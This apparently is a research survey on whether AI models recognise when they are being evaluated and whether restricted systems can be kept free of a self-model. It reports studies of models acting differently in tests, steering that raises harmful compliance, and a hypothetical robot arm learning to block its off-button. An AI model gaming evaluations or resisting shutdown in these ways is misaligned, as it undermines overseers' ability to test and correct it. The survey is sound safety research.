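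Two models that had only been through the first stage of training, predicting text, already showed the separation. The text used in this stage includes many exams and chats, and a model has to distinguish them to predict what comes next. So a probe that detects the type of document should find a signal at this stage, though finding one doesn't rule out that the probe detects something more.

A better comparison would use the same tasks in testing and deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. It collects deployment data from the institute's own use of the coding assistant Claude Code. If a strange task makes a model suspect a test, the same task will do so in real use, so the evaluation still represents deployment reasonably well. A difference that remains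 when the tasks match would be better evidence that the model recognises the test.

### A label for each prompt

All these studies label a prompt by where it came from, which leaves open whether the model recognised it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to label that recognition directly. The documents about Guild AI describe X100 models as adding a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After training on the documents, the model did this but also discussed it at length in its reasoning, so the researchers trained it further to add the sign without the discussion.

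The share of answers with the sign changed sharply with what the researchers told the model about its situation.

| Prompts | Told only that it is an X100 | Also told it is an evaluation | Also told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge benchmark (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
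| Simulated workplace dilemmas (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2% | 0.4% | not reported |

The first two rows are good evidence that the sign depends on more than format, because the sign appears or disappears while the questions stay the same. The sign could still be a response to the word "evaluation" in the instructions. The last row is a reason for caution because the model almost never produced the sign in these dilemmas, even when told outright that it was in an evaluation. Either it didn't treat the statement as true or it had learned to produce the sign only with prompts like those in its training.

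Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built each method on the original model, so none used information about what the sign meant. The best of ten linear probes had a median ranking score of 66.1% across four sets of prompts, and was no better than chance on two of them. A method that translates activations into likely words scored 71.7% at best. A second model, trained to answer questions about activations, scored 63.2%.

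High scores on single benchmarks could also mislead. In one, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with a score of 97.3%. So probes have not reliably detected whether a model recognises a test, even with a label for each prompt and in a model that relies on conspicuous cues.

### Whether it changes what models do

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports the clearest effects on behaviour. It studies three models that write out their reasoning. Another model marked passages of this reasoning that mentioned a possible test, and probes learned to distinguish them from passages that dealt only with the task. The probes were 92.7% to 95.4% accurate, but the passages about tests often contain words like "testing", which makes them easier to identify.

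The researchers then edited each model's weights along the probe's direction. In QwQ-32B, the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned a test rose from 17.7% to 57.9% with one edit and fell to 0.8% with the opposite edit. They also measured how often the models carried out harmful requests that named real institutions, such as a request to forge a university transcript.

| Model | Unedited | Edited towards "unaware" | Edited towards "aware" |
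|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.3% | 27.5% |

These changes are large, and the direction behind them comes from models' reasoning about their own conversation, so this is the best candidate for a belief that affects behaviour. But the edits also changed how often the models treated a request as hypothetical. Editing QwQ-32B towards awareness raised that rate from 32.0% to 71.2%. The unedited model already carried out 69.7% of requests that named obviously fictional institutions, about twice the rate for real ones. So the edited model may comply more because it treats the harm as imaginary, whether or not it also represents itself as being tested.

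Suspecting that the user is running a test also differs from recognising a stage of development, because a deployed model can be right that a curious user is testing it.

Nayan and colleagues steered the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "evaluation" or "deployment" at three layers, which changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points in either direction. They added random steering as a control, and it had no such effect. As with QwQ-32B, the model became less safe when steered towards "evaluation", the opposite of what we would expect from a model that behaves well only in tests. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering had hardly any effect in a different task. They instructed their model to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, while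 adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

A model may also act on a belief that it is being evaluated without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program uses) more often in evaluations. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of an evaluation. One model still used type hints 7.0% more often in evaluation-like contexts, and in a second model the gap was 65.3%. This shows that the behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention an evaluation, but because these models were trained to behave this way, it doesn't show that ordinary models do the same.

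### Agents without language

Apparently no one has published a test of situational awareness in an agent without language. The benchmarks use questions in words, and the probe studies use prompts or written reasoning. Premises 4 to 6 are therefore both untested and unsupported for game agents.

There is also reason to expect a negative result from ordinary game agents, because they are never rewarded for distinguishing training from testing. Every episode in a training run belongs to the same stage, and test episodes normally leave the weights unchanged, so the agent learns nothing lasting from them. The two stages may well differ in ways the agent could detect. For example, developers often have an agent choose moves partly at random in training but always take the most likely move in testing, and an agent that receives its past actions as input would have the information to tell the stages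 apart. But it would not have learned what that difference meant unless its designers had built a game in which some episodes counted as tests and the agent gained from recognising them.

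## What it would mean to keep a restricted system free of a self-model

Ordinary game agents probably have no information about developers or tests. Some safety researchers would like to guarantee that far more capable systems also lack this information. One candidate is a domain-restricted system, an AI that is very good at one subject, such as protein chemistry, but lacks knowledge of people, itself, or both.

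To protect itself from shutdown, a system has to connect its own operation with a computer that somebody can switch off, and to manipulate its users, it has to connect its answers with what they do next. A system that doesn't represent itself as something that affects the world seems to have no basis for planning to do either.

### A world model without a "me"

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes worked out this idea in a 2019 blog post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. His oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would build a detailed world model by learning to predict hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as the whole internet, from the rest. He calls such a system self-unaware if its world model doesn't contain the system, its parts or its effects as "specially-flagged entities".

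The oracle could still have plenty of information about itself. Byrnes imagines one running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might learn from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer, and it might even read its own source code. But it would reason about the project as it reasons about everything else and never conclude that the project is "me". Perry was in the same position in the supermarket before he realised that he was the one spilling the sugar. The oracle lacks a self-tag, which in its case would mark a computation rather than a body.

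By this standard, Byrnes counts ordinary reinforcement learning agents as self-aware, because their models include a special concept of their own actions. That description fits an agent with a forward model, but it fits less well if the agent has only a policy.

People would have to question the oracle in the third person. A program would search the world model for the most likely scenario in which somebody cures cancer within ten years, and researchers would then try the treatment it describes. Once newspapers had reported the success, a similar query about Alzheimer's disease might return a scenario in which scientists in Mexico ask their own oracle. The answer would then depend on what the oracle predicts an oracle would say. Byrnes therefore suggests asking how a group "with no access to any AI oracles" would find the cure. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later identified predicting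 other AI systems' outputs as a potentially fatal problem for predictive models generally.

Byrnes thought that deception, manipulation and self-preservation were "completely out of the question" for such a system, but he expected some bad answers. For example, the most likely way for cancer to end might be a plague that kills everyone, and the system's scenario might leave out the plague. Users could ask about side effects, though, and he expected the replies to be honest, if imperfect.

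### The objection that nobody knows how to build one

Byrnes later corrected two of his examples of self-unaware systems. The first was any system that takes an input, runs a deterministic computation and produces an output. A commenter pointed out that a reinforcement learning agent can also be a deterministic program. The second was an imaginary unlimited computer that searches for the simplest program able to predict all the data on the internet. The search has no concept of "me", but Byrnes conceded that the program it finds might have one. The second correction is more serious, because training a neural network is also a search for something that predicts well, and designers understand the search much better than its result.

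The commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but objected mainly that "we have no idea how to do this" and that we could not tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. A system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training for accuracy could produce the knowledge that the designers wanted to keep out.

Another commenter suggested never giving the system data that its own outputs had influenced, but doubted that anyone could do this thoroughly. The commenter had worked at a company that removed personal details from customer data to the legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

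Byrnes replied that harm requires the system to have both self-knowledge, such as a record that it wrote a 0 into a certain register, and knowledge of the consequences, such as how programmers react to what they find there. He proposed removing only the self-knowledge. Software might label some variables as part of the world model and others as information about the system, and a formal check might then prove that the two never mix.

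Such labels suit variables that programmers define, but in a neural network, training determines what the activations encode. A checker could confirm that the network receives no log of its own operations as input, but couldn't rule out that it has inferred some of the same facts from its data.

Commenters also questioned whether harm requires self-knowledge. One imagined a program designed only to fill memory with zeros. By chance, it finds a security flaw that lets it overwrite other programs' memory, then network requests that return more zeros, and eventually it floods the internet with traffic. Byrnes distinguished repeating an action that happened to work, as evolving bacteria do, from choosing an action through foresight. He thinks that only foresight about the real world is unusually dangerous, and that it requires self-awareness. The example shows that removing a self-model would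 at most prevent planned interference with people and off-switches, and would leave accidental interference possible, though the commenter admitted that the program would need a great deal of luck to cause a catastrophe.

### Later versions

Within weeks, Byrnes dropped the requirement. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, from August 2019, he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. He also suspected it would make the world model worse, since it is useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He proposed instead that developers choose all the training data in advance, freeze the model after training, and ask only about imaginary worlds without advanced AI. He later added a note saying that he is no longer excited about this direction either.

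In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes called the term "self-awareness" his "first and biggest mistake". He now asked whether a system does "4th-wall-breaking" processing, meaning that it takes some computational step because of that step's anticipated effects outside the intended algorithm. A system can have self-knowledge without doing this. For example, a predictor could be given its own activations from one step as a prediction target for the next. It would learn a partial model of itself, but it needn't adjust its activations to make them easier to predict. A robot that learns by trial and error does 4th-wall-breaking processing when it repeats a movement because that movement earned reward, even if the robot has no self-model.

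Byrnes also describes a case in which a lack of self-knowledge causes the problem. People secretly read a learning system's predictions about stock prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of rises therefore come true more often, and it gradually stops predicting falls. The system ends up making self-fulfilling prophecies without representing itself. One of Byrnes's remedies is to give the system data on what people read and did, so that it can learn that its own predictions led to the purchases.

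A commenter on the 2021 post objected that training might produce a network that plans real-world effects, even if nothing rewards those effects, because a planner is the simplest network that does the task well. Byrnes thought a network without such planning would be simpler when the task is only to predict, but he wasn't certain.

*Building selfless agents to avoid instrumental self-preservation* (2023), by a forum user called blallo, tries to remove the self from agents built on language models. Whenever the model produces a thought that refers to the agent, the same model rejects it and tries again. A thought such as "Prevent internet outages" might serve self-preservation without mentioning the agent, so another call to the model must explain each action before it enters a permanent memory. A checker shuts the agent down if it finds a self-reference in that memory.

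blallo acknowledges that this doesn't prevent an agent from seeking power for other reasons, and that it doesn't suit cars or appliances, which often need to understand themselves. An opponent could also destroy the agent by making it self-aware. False alarms would be a problem too. If the checker wrongly flagged a self-reference after 1% of actions, the agent would have only a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of surviving 100 actions. The post argues that missed references become easier to catch as they accumulate in memory, but a model that overlooks one kind of self-reference may overlook it every time.

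The best-known relative of the oracle is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It estimates the probability of statements, with no goals and "no built-in situational awareness". It keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer. Users would leave the AI out of their queries or stipulate that it is disconnected from the world. They concede that a hidden agent could still try to infer its situation from the wording of a query. A user could also turn the system into an agent by asking what an agent would do, carrying out the answer, and including the results in the next query.

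A year later, the group no longer relied on the system's ignorance of its own effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, let the system forecast what its published answers will cause. Training must never reward it for those effects, which is why they call it disinterested. They prove that, under stated conditions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

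Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof assumes a limit on C, and the researchers argue separately that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors.

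They admit that the network could hold beliefs, including a self-model, that never appear in the sentences it uses to explain its predictions. The argument for safety is that training gives the system no stake in acting on a self-model. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this design as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Three rules and what they cost

Anyone who still wants a restricted system without a self-model has to specify what the system must lack. A *body-state rule* would forbid any decodable fact about the system's body or possessions. A *control rule* would forbid a self-tag and a forward model. A *self-knowledge rule* would allow both but forbid representations of the system's own policy, training or limits.

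The table applies the rules to a chess engine like AlphaZero, a maze agent that sees only nearby squares, a camera-guided robot arm that packs parts, and a model that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

| System | Gives up under the body-state rule | Gives up under the control rule | Gives up under the self-knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Nothing, unless its pieces count as possessions | Searching through future moves | The network that predicts its own search |
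| Maze agent | Keeping track of where it is | Planning its route step by step | Forecasts of its own later choices |
| Robot arm | Its joint angles, and so nearly all control | Allowing for delays and heavy loads | Predicting which parts it will drop |
| Protein model | Nothing | Nothing | Its confidence scores, on a strict reading |

The body-state rule is the easiest to check, because an investigator knows the true joint angles and can train a probe to predict them. It is also nearly impossible to satisfy, because the arm receives its joint angles as input, so a probe could probably read them from the network even before the network is trained. The rule also removes very little risk, since language models can be situationally aware without a body to track.

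The control rule comes closest to Byrnes's original proposal. If it worked, the system couldn't plan what to bring about through its own outputs. But a chess engine searches by working out what each move does to the board. Without that, it would have to choose its move in a single pass through the network.

It may be impossible to keep a broadly capable agent free of a self-model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, including the effects of its own actions. It also gives an algorithm that recovers an approximate model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random,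 though the model recovered from random agents is less accurate. Neither result shows that the agent uses such a model when it acts.

A maze agent could work without a self-model by using a narrow strategy, such as always following the right-hand wall. A robot arm is less able to do so. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes learning how actions influence outcomes as particularly relevant to physical tasks. Janny and colleagues trained a wheeled robot without realistic delays, and it almost always failed in the real building.

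An auditor could look for violations of the control rule by running the recovery algorithm, or by swapping the controls of two figures to test for a self-tag. But a forward model of a gripper doesn't have to contain anything about users or off-switches, so the rule could severely impair the arm while removing little of the risk that motivated it.

The self-knowledge rule covers the information that matters most, and lets the maze agent and the robot arm keep track of their bodies. But it has some unexpected drawbacks. For example, AlphaZero could no longer learn to predict its own search. Designers could train it on other players' games instead, but Bengio and colleagues note that a program trained only on expert human games of Go learns to play like the best humans, whereas self-play made AlphaGo better than any of them.

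AlphaFold, the best-known protein model, gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, estimating how wrong the model is likely to be there. A system with no body and no actions could therefore break the self-knowledge rule by estimating its own errors. Removing the scores would make AlphaFold less useful and probably less safe. The Scientist AI proposed in 2025 would break the rule in the same way, since its designers want it to learn how reliable its own outputs are.

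A sensible version of the rule would allow estimates of error and predictions of the system's own choices within its subject area. It would still forbid information about how developers trained the system, whether they are testing it, and who can change it or switch it off. All four systems could follow this narrower rule and lose almost nothing. An auditor would have trouble using probes to check compliance, though, because facts about training don't vary while the system runs.

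### Whether body tracking leads to the rest

Someone could object that even the narrower rule is unstable, because a system that tracks its body may go on to learn everything else. This could partly happen in the maze. An agent that remembers its positions and actions can work out which figure it controls and what each move does. If it also remembers turning left at 18 of the last 20 forks, it has the data for a crude model of its own policy. It will build one only if predicting its own choices helps it earn reward, and the narrower rule allows such a model anyway.

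A maze agent seems unable to infer that it has developers or is being tested. The maze contains no people, and its layout doesn't reveal who built it. Even an agent that remembered earlier episodes could treat their fixed length as one more rule of the maze. Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that this barrier is perfect. Some people suspect, using only information from inside our universe, that it is a simulation, and a few may even try to influence whoever is running it. But they already had the concepts of a computer, a simulation and a person with purposes, and a maze agent has no evident source for any of them.

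The robot arm differs because its environment contains its operators. Suppose its camera sees somebody press a red button, after which the arm stops for an hour. The arm already tracks its gripper and predicts what will happen to it. If its reward depends on how many parts it packs, it could learn that a hand near the button leads to lost reward, and that moving a box in front of the button prevents this. Blocking the button would then be much like clearing an obstacle. The arm wouldn't have to represent that it is an AI, that anyone trained it, or even that the hand belongs to a person.

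Here, body tracking supplies the self-knowledge in Byrnes's two-part account of harm, and the camera supplies information about consequences. The narrower rule forbids information about who can switch the system off, but the arm only needs to learn that pressing a button stops its gripper. So a system allowed to track its body can still acquire one dangerous kind of knowledge whenever its controls are part of its domain. Designers could move the button out of the camera's view and the arm's reach, and leave interrupted runs out of the training data so that being stopped doesn't reduce its reward. A chess engine doesn't need these precautions as long as its only inputs are chess positions.

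Body tracking hardly matters for systems that handle language. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from identifying oneself as an AI to predicting one's own behaviour. None of them involves a body, and the paper describes systems developing this awareness through logical reasoning. If designers attach a language model to the chess engine to explain its moves, the combined system will have information about AI training and testing, no matter how little the engine has.

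### What an audit can and cannot establish

Restricting a system's inputs can provide a real guarantee about some facts. Let F be a fact such as whether the current game is a test, let X be everything the system has received, including its training data, and let H be its activations. If F can affect H only through X, then

I(F; H) ≤ I(F; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose developers draw test positions and ordinary positions from the same source and present them in the same way. Then X reveals nothing about F, the right-hand side is zero, and no probe of any kind can do better than guessing.

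The guarantee holds only if X includes every channel. In his August 2019 post, Byrnes gives the deliberately silly example of a computer that takes longer to read a 1 than a 0. A predictor with access to timing information would find that pattern and use it. The guarantee also covers only which stage the system is in, so the system could still represent that tests exist if its training data suggested it.

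Auditors can inspect the input format of a chess engine or a protein model fairly completely, but text is much harder to inspect. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes deleting documents that describe how models work inside, to help prevent self-awareness, and suggests that this might make models much safer with almost no loss of general ability. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* applies the same principle to dangerous subjects. A model that never learned how to make a bomb can't help much with one, even if somebody removes its refusals. But relatively few documents contain bomb-making instructions, whereas a great many ordinary texts mention that companies train and test AI systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on whether situational awareness can be prevented is still in its early stages.

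Probes are more useful for catching violations than for ruling them out. A probe that finds nothing may be too simple or aimed at the wrong layer, and even one that finds something may only be picking up traces of training. Auditors could make a negative result more informative by training a second copy of the system to represent the forbidden fact and running the same probes on it. If the probes missed the fact there, their failure to find it in the original would mean little. The models that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark suspected evaluations are close to such a copy, and the best linear probe did only modestly better than chance on them.

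Behavioural tests don't require knowing where in a system to look for a self-model. *Me, Myself, and AI*, by Laine and colleagues, introduced a dataset that tests whether language models can recognise their own writing, predict their own behaviour and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. *No-self as an alignment target* proposes measuring how readily a model shuts down after prompts designed to bring out a sense of self. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises studies of situational awareness for failing to separate calibration, memorisation and consistent behaviour from true self-modelling. This problem makes low scores weaker evidence as well as high ones, because a model might fail a test only because it had never memorised the public facts about itself. These tests also rely on language, so a chess engine couldn't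 take them.

Even a perfect record gives limited assurance. If a system breaks a rule with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 clean trials would give an auditor 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. But this applies only to situations like the ones tested, and it assumes that the system behaves the same way outside tests. A system that can recognise tests might not, so using this assumption to show that a system can't recognise tests is circular. Restricting the inputs avoids this problem because the inequality holds however the system behaves.

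The closest thing to a real audit of this kind is a safety case from Google DeepMind, which argued that a model could not scheme because it lacked stealth and situational awareness. Outside reviewers objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the argument described the base model and not the larger system that people would deploy. They also warned against treating situational awareness as something a model either has or lacks. A pre-trained model may have general knowledge about AI systems and evaluations that narrow tests don't bring out, and building the model into an agent can make that knowledge usable. Likewise, an audit of a restricted system such as a protein model covers the model with the inputs, memory and tools it had at the time, and anyone who later connects it to a language model has built an unaudited system.
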